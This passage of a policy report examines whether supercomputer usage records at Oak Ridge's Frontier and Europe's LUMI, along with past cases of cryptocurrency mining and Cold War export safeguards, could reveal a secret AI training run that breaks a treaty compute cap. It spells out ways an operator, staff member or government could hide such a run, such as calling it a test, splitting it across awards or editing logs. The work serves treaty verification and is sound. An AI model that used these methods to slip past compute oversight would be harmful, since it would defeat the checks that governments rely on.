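The inspector would do better to work from the operator's database, which Oak Ridge calls RATS (Resource and Allocation Tracking System) and treats as the authoritative source for most data on projects and users. The centre tracks node-hours by job and can add them up by programme, project and user. With the individual jobs and their dates, the inspector could settle the question of the two Januaries in minutes. In 2024, the developers added daily totals for programmes with very large numbers of small jobs. These are convenient for reporting, but a treaty would have to require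 the operator to keep the underlying job entries.

### Spending over budget

INCITE projects used 4.6 million node-hours more than their combined budget, with the centre's encouragement. The programme had run slightly behind for much of the year and Oak Ridge wanted to deliver all the promised time, so from October 2024 it let INCITE projects that had used up their awards keep their normal queue priority until they reached 125% of the award.

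The extra quarter on an award of 2.2 million node-hours is enough for a run as large as MIRI's cap allows. The reviewers who approved the original request never considered those extra hours. But an auditor can't treat every overrun as a warning sign, because the programme as a whole overran by 12% and Oak Ridge presents this as an achievement. Requiring projects to explain briefly how they used hours beyond their award would help.

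Summit had an even looser arrangement. Oak Ridge kept it running for an extra year under a programme called SummitPLUS and, to keep the machine busy, deliberately promised about 1.5 times as much computing time as it expected to have. Awards on a machine run this way can exceed what the hardware could deliver, so an auditor would learn very little about its use by adding them up.

### Discretionary time

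The centre's management allocates about a tenth of Frontier's time itself. Recipients of this discretionary time include teams that need to test their programs before applying to INCITE or ALCC, newcomers to supercomputing, and research partnerships, some with companies, that serve the goals of the laboratory or DOE. Projects typically last up to a year. The average award on Frontier in 2024 was about 28,800 node-hours, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Such a run is a twentieth of MIRI's cap but above the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

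Discretionary projects have the best records in one respect, even though they don't go through one of the big competitions. An appendix to the assessment lists every discretionary project on Frontier, about 200 in all, with its leader, institution, title, most recent allocation and actual use. Their use adds up to 6,773,098 node-hours, only eight more than the programme's total in the main text, which rounding would explain.

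An outsider can calculate from this list that only four projects used enough time for a run at MIRI's cap, assuming 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per node-hour.

| Project | Leader's institution | Most recent allocation | Used in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI foundation model for weather and climate | Oak Ridge | 20,000 | 1,900,161 |
| EXAALT, molecular dynamics for materials | Los Alamos | 1,000,000 | 1,038,718 |
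| Molecular dynamics for drug discovery | University of Melbourne | 20,000 | 806,701 |
| Cholla, astrophysics | University of Pittsburgh | 15,000 | 571,379 |

The four projects took nearly two thirds of all discretionary time. None of the others could have trained a forbidden model alone, whatever it was really doing. But the others used about 2.5 million node-hours in total, enough for several of them to have trained one together, so an auditor would still want to check whether the same people appear in more than one project.

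The weather project most needs explaining because it trained AI models and used 95 times its most recent allocation. Its hours were more than two and a half times the median INCITE award for 2026, and would have amounted to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP if they had all gone into one run. This may be innocent, since the list gives only the latest allocation, which may have been a small addition to a much larger one, and a research team would normally spread its time over many experiments. But an outsider can't confirm either explanation from the appendix.

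The Melbourne project looks similar, with 40 times its latest allocation, but there is more evidence of large-scale work. Its leader, Giuseppe Barca, also led the team that won the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize, one of the most prestigious awards in supercomputing, for a molecular simulation on Frontier. The centre says the simulation was 1,000 times larger and faster than any earlier one of its kind. This makes the 800,000 node-hours much easier to believe, although the prize doesn't prove that they all went into that work.

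The titles alone would be a poor guide to how much computing the projects used. An inspector couldn't tell from the titles what "Bluestone", "brisbane" and "von" were for, but the three projects together used only 112 node-hours. A project called "trillion parameter model training" would alarm any inspector, but it used no node-hours.

Project leaders can also check the list, and they can look up their project's use on the centre's website, myOLCF. If the operator recorded a secret run under the project of a chemist in Copenhagen, the chemist might notice that the total was far too large for the work the group had done. This protection is weaker when the project leader works for the operator. Oak Ridge staff lead projects, including the weather project, that used about 38% of the discretionary time.

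The appendix doesn't cover INCITE or ALCC, whose projects used nine times as many node-hours. The centre already has the figures, so it could easily list these projects' actual use, which would let outsiders compare each INCITE project's use with its published award.

### Staff and vendors

Between 3.5 million and 6.1 million node-hours remain outside the three programmes. The assessment doesn't break them down, but it notes that its figures by programme leave out staff and vendor projects, and it describes some of the work that staff and vendors do.

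Benchmarks are one example. In 2024, Oak Ridge staff worked with AMD to improve Frontier's score on Linpack, the test used for the best-known ranking of supercomputers, and ran it on 9,604 nodes. A job that size uses almost 10,000 node-hours every hour. The staff also adapted communication software for Frontier's network, which presumably took a lot of testing.

Staff also train language models. Oak Ridge researchers developed FORGE, a benchmark that trains a language model on 257 billion tokens of scientific text, and bidders for Frontier's successor have to show how well their hardware runs it. By the usual rule of thumb, a model trained on that much text would need about 650 billion parameters to reach 10^24 FLOP, so this kind of test would probably stay below MIRI's cap. It would still need approval if the model had about 6.5 billion parameters or more. The centre may have charged some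 of this work to discretionary projects rather than to staff accounts, but the totals don't show whether it did.

This is probably the weakest entry in the balance. Even the lower estimate is enough for six runs at the cap, and the higher one is enough for nearly 11. There is no published proposal to check the use against, and the people who use the time also run the machine and keep its records. A staff member who wanted to train a secret model might only have to call it a test, while a visiting scientist would have to deceive the operator.

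Maintenance and testing need a lot of time on a machine like this, so a treaty couldn't forbid them. It could require the operator to list them as it lists discretionary projects, with a name, a purpose and the node-hours used. Oak Ridge's appendix shows that this is practical for 200 projects a year.

### Who vets the users

Every usage record on Frontier names a user whom Oak Ridge has vetted. To get an account, a person must join an approved project with its leader's agreement, and their institution must sign an agreement with the laboratory. Applicants who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents need approval through the laboratory's system for foreign access. Staff check citizens and permanent residents, and their institutions, against lists of restricted parties. A notary or a registrar designated by the centre verifies the user's identity and the security token they use to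 log in.

An ordinary user would therefore find it hard to get a false name into the log. The operator, which issues the accounts, could do it much more easily, as could a government that can supply a real person with real papers.

In a separate check, an export control officer at the laboratory reads each project's scope of work and assigns it to one of three categories. Category 1 is open fundamental research without proprietary or sensitive data. Category 2 covers proprietary or sensitive work and some controlled technology, and category 3 extends to health records and military technology. Leaders of projects in categories 2 and 3 must attend a security call before they can start.

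The officer wants to know whether the work is sensitive, and has little reason to ask whether it needs so many node-hours. But the categories would help foreign inspectors plan. Few people should object to inspectors seeing the inputs and outputs of category 1 projects. The other projects would need some way of checking the work without exposing the data, and inspectors could judge the size of that problem from the node-hours those projects use.

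Oak Ridge's security staff also watch what users do. In 2024 they recorded 21 incidents above the normal background and found that no attacker had compromised the systems. They have a tool called SLIME that spot-checks AI datasets in the centre's storage for malicious or unwanted data, and they plan to extend it to language models that users bring. SLIME is meant for computer security, but a tool that can find AI models on a file system could also help an inspector.

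### Who reviews the accounts

The assessment carries the names of about 50 people at Oak Ridge, which a company manages under contract to DOE. DOE supplies the questions and formulas, agrees the targets with the centre, and reviews the result. It made no recommendations when it reviewed the previous year's assessment. The front matter includes the usual disclaimer that the US government, its agencies and their employees accept no responsibility for the "accuracy, completeness, or usefulness" of the information, although an inspector would want someone to vouch for its accuracy and completeness.

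Besides the annual document, the centre sends DOE monthly and quarterly reports, holds weekly calls with it, and since 2024 has generated a weekly report automatically from its database. A foreign verifier would need something closer to that schedule, because the public totals for 2024 appeared in April 2025, more than a year after a 57-hour run in January 2024 would have ended.

DOE's targets also serve a different purpose, which is to ensure that scientists get a reliable machine. Frontier beat them comfortably in 2024, when it was up for 98.49% of the year against a target of 85%. If the centre had closed it for another 1,180 hours of supposed maintenance, it would still have met that target, and about 11 million node-hours would have disappeared from the balance.

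## PRACE and EuroHPC: one machine, several allocation systems

The US Department of Energy owns Frontier, at Oak Ridge, so one government is responsible for every award of time on it. European supercomputers often have several funders, and each gets a share of the time. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) allocates half the time on LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, and eleven countries divide the other half, each allocating its portion under its own rules. An auditor drawing up a node-hour balance would need records from all twelve bodies. That is more work than at Oak Ridge, but it also means that no single government controls all the records.

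### From PRACE to EuroHPC

European countries shared computing time before they started to buy machines together. From 2010, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), an association based in Brussels, pooled time on the largest national supercomputers and offered it to researchers across Europe. France, Germany, Italy and Spain provided the first machines and continued to own and run them. Researchers had to send only one proposal, to PRACE, and a single peer review decided who got the time.

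The EU created the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly with its partner countries. The JU owns or co-owns the machines, and computing centres in the EU, called hosting entities, operate them (EuroHPC JU, 2021). Its Governing Board, which includes the European Commission and the participating states, decides who may use the EU's share. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the JU has allocated time since April 2021, and PRACE ran the first calls for it.

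The handover took several years. In May 2023, *Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (Meštrović, 2023) described the process on the JU's behalf but still sent applicants to PRACE's website. An older version of *EuroHPC Access*, part of the user guide for HPC Vega, a EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, also told users to send their final reports to PRACE. By November 2024, the EuroHPC JU had its own application portal and was setting up a committee of experts to rank proposals. Anyone investigating a project from 2022 might therefore have to search two archives.

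### How a project gets its hours

Large projects apply for either Regular or Extreme Scale Access. *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives size limits of 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours for Regular Access and 100,000 to 3 million for Extreme Scale. Each machine has its own limits within these ranges, and both kinds of award last a year.

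Each of LUMI's GPU nodes has four AMD chips of the same model as Frontier's, so the earlier estimate of 560,000 node-hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP should apply to them too. In 2023, the smallest Extreme Scale request the JU accepted for these nodes was 775,000 node-hours. Every project that got such an award had enough time to exceed MIRI's proposed cap in a single run.

The application form requires the research field, the team, the part of the machine and the codes. Applicants also upload a plan justifying the request, with evidence of the software's performance, a data management plan, milestones and a timetable. The application is close to what INCITE requires and, as a declaration of scientific use, has the same limits.

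Meštrović sets out the path of an Extreme Scale proposal, which takes about six months:

1. The JU makes an administrative check, and technical experts, including representatives of the computing centres, assess whether the work is feasible on the machine.
2. Scientists score the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality and efficiency of the plan. It needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total.
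3. The applicants can respond, and a rapporteur writes a report on the proposal.
4. The Access Resource Committee, a group of senior scientists and engineers, ranks the proposals.
5. A resource allocation panel works down the ranking and hands out the available hours.
6. The Governing Board adopts the list.

Regular proposals took about four months in 2023 and went to panels for each field instead of the Access Resource Committee. Under EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call (2025), the committee ranks them too. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists 19 October as the year's last Extreme Scale deadline, so those applicants should hear back by April 2027.

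For a treaty, this process has one advantage over the American ones. A government that wanted to give EU computing time to a fictitious project would have to get it past reviewers and a board it doesn't control. As with INCITE, though, it could still submit a good proposal from a real laboratory and run something else.

The process may also be more tolerant of padded requests. In Meštrović's worked example, the two best proposals get everything they asked for, and the third gets nothing although it passed. INCITE's committee, by contrast, may trim a request. If the European panel works as in the example, any excess in a highly ranked proposal would survive unless the reviewers marked it down as inefficient. Competition is strong, though. For the December 2022 deadline, applicants requested about two and a half times the available time on LUMI's GPU nodes.

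### What the project reports

The project leader must submit a final report within three months of the award's end. According to HPC Vega, the report contains the results obtained and "qualitative feedback on the use of the resources". This feedback might explain that a code ran badly on GPUs or that the queue was slow, but it can't replace the operator's list of jobs and their node-hours.

HPC Vega also lists a progress report, but only for projects that want to continue. *EuroHPC Regular Access Call is Open* (2022), a notice from ENCCS, Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, mentions continuation as an option that applicants had to justify. A project that stops after a year would therefore have to submit only the final report. For awards that began on 15 February 2026, that report is due in May 2027, about 15 months after the first jobs could have run. INCITE's quarterly updates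 would provide information much earlier.

The JU may reject future proposals from any member of a research group that fails to report. This would worry a real group that depends on computing time, but would hardly matter to a government that had invented the group. The JU also requires the project leader's employment contract to last more than three months beyond the award, presumably so that the leader is still there to write the report.

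### How LUMI's time is divided

The EU's share of a EuroHPC machine depends on how much the EU paid. According to a University of Stuttgart guide, 35% to 50% is allocated through the European calls. On LUMI it is half. CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, lists the consortium countries that share the rest: Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland.

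| Allocator | Share of LUMI | Method |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU | 50% | European calls with peer review; up to a fifth of this half can go to industry |
| Belgium | about 7.4% | Joint competition of the four Belgian bodies that invested, with three regular calls a year |
| Norway | about 2% | National Resource Allocation Committee, with two calls a year |
| Czech Republic | in proportion to its funding | Open competitions through IT4Innovations |
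| Finland and the seven other countries | in proportion to their funding | Each country's own rules |

*Introduction to LUMI* (2022) gives the Norwegian figure. Sigma2, which runs Norway's national research computing, treats the quota as an extension of the country's own resources, and LUMI's *Resource allocation* page describes all the national shares this way. This suits researchers, who can apply through a familiar system, but an auditor has to deal with eleven sets of rules, calendars and reviewers for half of one machine.

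The JU publishes its call documents, its scoring rules, and the total number of projects and node-hours it has awarded. Belgium advertises the conditions for its share, and Sigma2 announces when Norwegian researchers can apply. Such notices show how a country chooses its projects. To check how LUMI was used, an auditor would also need a list from each country of the node-hours every project was awarded and actually used.

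### What the EuroHPC records leave out

At the December 2022 deadline alone, the JU awarded 689 million core-hours on LUMI's GPU nodes. A core-hour is one processor core used for an hour, and each of these nodes has 64 cores, so the awards came to about 10.8 million node-hours. The JU and the consortium each have half of LUMI, so the consortium's half should provide at least as much computing. Someone who counted only the EuroHPC awards would therefore miss enough computing for 19 runs at MIRI's cap.

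Even a small national share can be significant. By the same calculation, Belgium's 7.4% is at least 1.6 million node-hours a year, enough for nearly three such runs. Norway's 2% is at least 430,000 node-hours, about three quarters of one run.

LUMI has no hardware dedicated to any allocator, and all users can reach the whole system within the rules of the queue, so an inspector couldn't isolate European use by watching one part of the machine. A Norwegian project could run on Tuesday on the same nodes that a EuroHPC project used on Monday. Only the scheduler's log, with the right project attached to each job, shows which allocator's time a job used.

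The projects are also managed in three administrative systems. According to LUMI's user documentation, the Puhuri service manages national projects for every consortium country except Finland, which has its own system. Puhuri also manages EuroHPC projects from before 15 April 2026, while newer ones are on the EuroHPC Federation Platform. An auditor examining all of 2026 would have to combine records from the three systems without counting a project twice or missing one because of the switch to the new platform.

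Researchers in the consortium countries can apply for both national and European computing time, so a team could split one training run between two awards, as it could with INCITE and ALCC. In either case, only the operator's log would record the whole run.

### Why the totals don't measure computing

By November 2024, the JU had awarded 63 million node-hours to 75 Extreme Scale projects and 26 million to 189 Regular ones. Its faster AI calls had awarded another 1 million to 25 projects. These calls are designed to give projects access within a month (EuroHPC JU, 2024) and also require a final report. By October 2025, the JU's total had reached 145 million node-hours for 2,334 projects. This project count is probably so much higher because it includes small awards for benchmarks and software development, some of only a few hundred node-hours.

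These totals are a reasonable measure of how busy the programmes are, but an auditor can't convert them into FLOP without knowing which nodes the projects used. LUMI's nodes without GPUs each have 128 processor cores and a peak of about 10 trillion single-precision operations per second. The four GPUs in one of its GPU nodes have a combined peak of more than 1,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For AI training, an hour on the GPU node can provide roughly 150 times as much computation, but an hour on either type counts as one node-hour.

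At a third of peak speed, 145 million node-hours would be about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP on LUMI's GPU nodes and less than 2 × 10^24 on its CPU nodes. The same published total could therefore be enough compute to exceed the former American reporting threshold, or too little for two runs at MIRI's cap.

Core-hours make the comparison worse because they count ordinary processor cores and ignore GPUs. One node-hour equals 128 core-hours on LUMI's ordinary nodes, 64 on its GPU nodes and 32 on the GPU nodes of Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy. In December 2022, the JU awarded more node-hours on LUMI's GPU nodes than on its ordinary nodes (10.8 million against 5.9 million), but fewer core-hours (689 million against 759 million). LUMI's own accounts use different units again, with separate budgets for GPU-hours, CPU-hours and storage, according to its *Get Started* page.

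Mistakes are easy to make with so many conversions. Meštrović's slides list exactly the same number of core-hours on offer for MareNostrum 5 in Spain as for LUMI's ordinary nodes. The MareNostrum 5 offer is based on 128 cores per node, but the minimum request in the same row is based on 112. Someone probably copied LUMI's figures as a placeholder, since MareNostrum 5 was not yet in service. An auditor should ask for node-hours by machine and node type and convert them independently.

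### Audits of money and audits of machine time

The JU has written unusually strong audit rights into its contracts with operators. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022) is a draft for a smaller machine that Greece was to host with Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro, and LUMI's contract may differ. The draft requires the operator to store data on access time and use in a "traceable and auditable way" and lets the JU audit both. The operator must also submit a yearly audit report on the use of access time by 31 March, and keep the audit records online for at least 90 days and then offline, normally until the agreement ends.

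The JU can visit the site or send an outside body, which is close to the access a treaty inspector would need. But it must give at least seven days' notice, which is long enough for a dishonest operator to stop a run and edit the log. The draft also requires the operator to report incidents without delay, which is sensible given that intruders broke into several European centres in 2020.

It is less clear how far these rights apply to the national shares. One clause lets the JU audit the allocation and use of the supercomputer's resources, apparently all of them. Another requires the operator to set up an audit procedure for users on request, but only for the computing time that the JU manages. The host country runs the allocation process for its own share.

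The operator's regular statistics probably wouldn't expose a hidden training run, although the full job log would show it immediately. The statistics include the number of jobs per user, the average job size and the total use of the machine. On 1,000 of LUMI's GPU nodes, a run at MIRI's cap would take about 23 days. If the user split it into 12 two-day jobs in a month with 10,000 one-node jobs, the average job size would rise from one node to 2.2, and the user's job count would be only 12.

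Public reporting is slower and less detailed. EuroHPC JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2022* (2023) has a chapter of about five pages on supercomputer access and another on performance indicators. According to EuroHPC JU's *Publications* page, the report for 2025 came out on 30 June 2026, almost 18 months after that year's first jobs.

The European Court of Auditors, the JU's outside auditor, checks how the JU handles money. Its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) gave the JU clean opinions on its accounts, revenue and payments. The auditors traced five payments to the organisations that received them. In one project they found weak supervision of staff's records of hours worked on research grants, and in another they found wrongly calculated daily pay rates. The section on the JU doesn't mention node-hours or access time.

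Auditors do have some reason to count node-hours, because under the draft agreement the EU pays its share of the operating costs according to the hours allocated to the JU. An operator that claimed too many hours would be overcharging the EU. But the payment would be the same whether a project used its hours for climate simulations or a language model. Checking how projects used their hours would also take staff, and the JU had only 40 at the end of 2024, with 14 of 39 new posts still vacant.

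### Whether sharing makes false records harder

Sharing helps most when the country that approves a fictitious project doesn't operate the machine. If Belgium wanted to hide a training run in its part of LUMI, it could approve a fictitious chemistry project without asking anyone else. But the jobs would run in Finland, where CSC would keep the log. Belgium would need CSC's help, or would have to hope that nobody there looked closely at a chemistry project running identical jobs for weeks.

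Protection against the operator is weaker. CSC couldn't easily charge a secret run to a Norwegian project if Norway checked its projects' use, but it could take a little time from every allocator instead. A run at MIRI's cap would need at most 2.6% of a year's time on LUMI's GPU nodes, and each allocator might attribute a loss of that size to maintenance. The draft agreement also accepts a machine that is busy for only 75% of its available time, which leaves a lot of idle time that belongs to no particular country.

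The twelve allocators are also less independent of one another than a rival power would want. Most of their countries are in the EU and the others work closely with it, so Chinese inspectors might reasonably treat them all as one side. A conspiracy would still have to include many more people than one on a national machine, and any of the governments could later fall out with the others or have an official who reveals it.

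The protection would be much stronger if each allocator received the complete job records for its own share every month, and the JU also received the records for idle and maintenance time. To change the log later without leaving a mismatch, CSC would then need matching changes to the copies in up to ten other countries and at the JU in Luxembourg.

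## Cryptocurrency mining on research supercomputers

Several people have used research supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency without approval from any allocation programme. Mining computers guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle billions of times, and a correct guess earns new coins. Like a secret training run, mining takes a lot of processor time and has nothing to do with the science in a project's proposal. In the cases where it is clear how the discovery began, it did not begin with operators reading node-hour accounts, so these cases don't show that an auditor could find a hidden training run that way.

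### Suspicious connections

The best-documented case involves a researcher who mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two American universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had paid for the computing, and the NSF Office of Inspector General reported the case to Congress in March 2014 without naming him. He had valid accounts and used time that belonged to NSF-funded projects, so the usage records would have shown an approved user working on an approved project.

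One centre noticed on a weekend that his account was behaving oddly and had an open connection to a site outside the United States, according to the office's *Closeout Memorandum*. Staff cut the connection and considered whether someone had stolen the account. When they contacted him, he said the computing was part of his research, but the centre later found that it was bitcoin mining.

The second centre seems to have looked only because the first one warned it. Its staff checked the user's recent activity, found more mining, and traced it to his home and office computers in another state. His own university then investigated and found that he had also been mining Litecoin, another currency, on its machines. A single alert exposed mining at three institutions, two of which apparently hadn't noticed it themselves. The records helped a lot once staff knew whose to read, so an auditor with a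 whistleblower's tip could probably learn more from them than one searching for anything unusual.

Both centres froze the accounts of the researcher and his whole group. The inspector general's investigators didn't find enough evidence of unauthorised access for a criminal case, presumably because he was an authorised user. NSF suspended him government-wide and eventually settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service.

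An outside connection may also have exposed the miners at the nuclear centre in Sarov, a closed Russian city, where security officers arrested several employees in 2018. According to the BBC's *Russian nuclear scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'*, the centre kept its supercomputer off the internet to prevent intrusion, and an attempt to connect it alerted the security department.

It is less certain that they used the supercomputer. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites the court's press service, which said that three employees had mined on unused work computers through the institute's local network. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) refers to a supercomputer, but reports from court materials that the three mostly worked at night on unused computers,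 from May to September 2017. If these were ordinary office machines, the supercomputer's scheduler would not have recorded the mining, and even a perfect node-hour balance would not have revealed it.

The punishments were much harsher than in the American case. One engineer was sentenced to three years and three months in a penal colony, and another received a four-year suspended sentence. The court fined the third 450,000 roubles, about $7,000 (The Moscow Times, *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab*, 2019).

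### Slow machines and complaints

In Australia, the miner was an IT contractor whom CSIRO, the national science agency, had hired to archive data and support software. He mined Ethereum and Monero in January and February 2018. The police began to investigate after CSIRO "detected a serious impairment of its infrastructure" and reported it, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers*. Information Age reports that he pleaded guilty and got a 15-month sentence, to be served in the community.

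This case is a warning about staff use of machines like Frontier. The contractor needed access to CSIRO's systems for his job and never had to write a scientific proposal to get it. CSIRO caught him because his mining degraded the systems' performance, which a more careful insider might have avoided.

Other users can notice misuse too. In October 2025, DICC, the computing centre at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur, announced that some users were deliberately misusing its machines. *Unauthorized Usage of HPC Resources* (2025) says the centre had been monitoring them for some time, and that its observations matched complaints from people who couldn't use the resources allocated to them. The centre did not say what the users were running, so it may not have been mining.

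Complaints are valuable to an auditor because they come from people outside the operator's staff, but they work best on a small or crowded machine. Frontier has so many idle nodes that a user who spread a run at MIRI's proposed cap over a year might not noticeably delay anyone.

### Warnings from other centres

In May 2020, intruders used researchers' login credentials to break into computing centres across Europe. At least a dozen supercomputers shut down, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, blamed a group moving from one academic data centre to the next to mine cryptocurrency.

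The evidence for mining is mixed. EGI (2020) said only that mining malware had affected the targets "in some instances". The University of Edinburgh, which ran the British national supercomputer ARCHER, called reports linking its incident to mining incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). James Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, where the intruders also entered a machine called Balena. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), he says that he and others were unconvinced by the mining explanation and thought it might be camouflage. It is unclear whether the intruders used much computing. The episode is therefore better evidence of how centres discover intruders than of how they discover mining.

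ARCHER's staff learned of the break-in from the machine's manufacturer, Cray/HPE, which recognised traces of an attack that another site had warned it about (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). According to Davenport, the German centre at Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh. News reached Bath late on 11 May through a mailing list for technical staff, and two days later the team there concluded that intruders had got into Balena. Bath later treated 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruders may have been active for eight days before anybody there had a reason to look for them.

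ARCHER's published usage figures barely reflect the incident, although it lasted from 11 to 21 May and Edinburgh took the service offline. The machine was 83% used in April, 80% in May and 82% in June. About ten days offline would have kept the May figure below 70% if it covered the whole month, so it presumably excludes downtime, as Frontier's figures do. The incident is clearer in the helpdesk statistics. Routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May because every user had to reset their password and upload a new login key.

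At one British centre, the intruder gained full administrator rights. Anyone with those rights can alter the machine's own logs, so even an honest operator may be unable to trust its records. Copies of the job records held elsewhere would help in this case, as they would against a dishonest operator.

ARCHER's operator responded by resetting credentials, restoring the file systems to an earlier state and adding more monitoring. Balena came back online on 22 May. Davenport said in a June 2026 talk that people without access to classified information still didn't know what the hack was.

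### How much computing the miners took

A fourth group of investigators, at Harvard, dealt with a smaller case. In February 2014, the university revoked one person's access to its research computers for mining dogecoin on its Odyssey cluster, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation*. The newspaper described the miner only as a member of the Harvard community. It isn't clear how staff found the operation. Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014) notes that the mining coincided with an expected change in dogecoin's price and repeats an estimate of what someone could have earned by mining on Odyssey for many days.

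| Case | Value of computing taken, or damage | Value of coins | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded centres | over $152,000 | $8,000 to $10,000, for about 78 bitcoins | unclear |
| CSIRO | at least A$76,000 | A$9,400 | two months at most |
| Sarov | about $16,000 to $18,000 | unclear | about five months |
| Harvard | unclear | hundreds, perhaps thousands, of dollars | possibly several days |

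These amounts can't be converted directly into FLOP, because mining mostly uses whole-number arithmetic. But a rough comparison is possible by estimating how much model training the miners could have done with the stolen computing time.

On Frontier, a run at MIRI's cap would take about 560,000 node-hours. The NSF researcher's $152,000 would have covered that only if an hour on a four-GPU node cost 27 cents, far less than cloud companies charge for an hour on one high-end GPU. The machines he used also dated from 2014 or earlier, so the same money bought much less computing than it would now.

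Harvard's Odyssey cluster could not have trained a forbidden model in any reasonable time. It had 14,000 processor cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). Even if the miner had used every core, and each had been as fast as a core in LUMI's much newer nodes, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have taken more than 80 years at a third of peak speed. This estimate is rough and leaves out any GPUs the cluster had.

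Training a model at that scale would require far more computing than any of these miners seem to have taken. Ordinary accounting should be a real obstacle for a user with a small allocation. An average discretionary award on Frontier would run out about a twentieth of the way through training, and the user would then have to ask the centre for more time or steal it from several other projects, whose leaders might notice.

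Accounting is a much weaker safeguard against someone who already has a large award. A dishonest project leader with the median INCITE award on Frontier could train the model and still have a fifth of the allocation left. No other user would lose time that the programme had promised them.

### Why a training run might be harder or easier to notice

Mining software has to exchange data with outside computers while it runs, because a coin is worth nothing until they accept the result. That probably explains why network connections feature in two of the cases. A training run doesn't need to exchange data while it runs, because a user can copy the text to the machine beforehand and take the finished model away afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is only about 140 gigabytes, and scientists routinely move larger files.

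In other respects, training is more conspicuous than mining. Miners can divide their work into small, independent pieces and run them on whatever nodes are free. A large training run usually needs many nodes that communicate constantly for days or weeks, so its jobs should stand out in the log. Colleagues might also notice that the promised science was not getting done. They would probably have a reason to care, since in the NSF case the centres shut out the miner's whole research group.

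How fast the operator notices also matters. An intruder who had ten days on Frontier, the time between the presumed start of the attack on Bath and its discovery, could finish a training run at MIRI's cap using about 2,300 nodes, roughly a quarter of the machine. The centre would very likely notice such a large job sooner. But if it noticed only on the last day, it would be too late to prevent the training, and the intruder might already have copied the model.

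These cases include only miners who were caught and publicly reported, so they can't show whether research centres are good at catching misuse. Nobody knows how many other miners there were. A centre that has never reported one may have had none, or may not have looked. The cases can show which signals have worked, but treaty negotiators couldn't use them to estimate the chance of catching a dishonest user.

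The operators also wanted misuse caught, as an auditor would. CSIRO called the police, and the American centre that found the bitcoin miner cut his connection and warned the other centres. An operator that had agreed to the computing, or a state that had ordered it, could have ignored the same signals.

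## American monitoring of exported supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s

In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government allowed a few supercomputers to be exported to countries whose operators it didn't trust to report misuse. The buyers promised to use them for peaceful work such as weather forecasting, and American officials wanted to make sure nobody designed nuclear weapons or missiles on them. This is probably the closest precedent for checking a declaration of scientific use, because one government tried to establish what a particular machine in another country was doing. Published sources describe the bargaining over these sales in much more detail than the monitoring that followed.

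### Why the United States and Japan agreed on controls

In the mid-1980s, Japan was the only country besides the United States that made supercomputers. American officials feared that Soviet scientists would use a supercomputer to design nuclear weapons or improve anti-submarine warfare. Those scientists might run their programs on a machine in another country, so refusing to sell supercomputers to the Soviet Union wasn't enough. In March 1984, American officials therefore decided to seek an agreement with Japan, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of formerly secret papers.

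Japan agreed to put a "no access" clause in its foreign supercomputer sales. The clause barred access by citizens of countries under embargo by CoCom, the committee through which Western governments and Japan coordinated limits on exports to communist states. Those countries then included China. By August 1985, Japan had also refused about three dozen visa applications to keep such citizens away from supercomputers in Japan.

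Excluding those at the Department of Defense, there were 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, 44 of them abroad. This number was small enough that the United States could negotiate the conditions of each sale separately.

According to the State Department papers, officials believed in monitoring because they thought scientists from embargoed countries were unlikely to do military work on a supercomputer if they expected to be watched. Such scientists had already had hundreds of hours on American machines, which some officials considered more than enough for significant military work. The papers give no example of anyone doing such work, so the case for monitoring rested on a theory of deterrence.

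### What a safeguard plan required

The main tool was the security safeguard plan, a set of conditions attached to the export licence. The Department of Commerce issued the licences through the bureau now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the plans were meant to ensure that high-performance computers were used for peaceful purposes, with stricter conditions where security concerns were greater. The requirements were in Supplement No. 3 to Part 742 of the Export Administration Regulations until April 2006.

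A sample plan that BIS later published for exporters describes an inspection with three parts:

- analysing any programs run on the computer, to make sure they fit the uses that the licence allows
- comparing current and archived usage logs with those uses and with the licence's restrictions
- checking that every user is acceptable.

These checks go further than a modern computing centre's accounts, because an inspector who can examine the program may be able to tell what a job computed. Archived logs would also let the inspector look for misuse between visits. But if the operator had deleted both the program and its log entry, the inspector would have nothing to compare unless a monitor had been present at the time.

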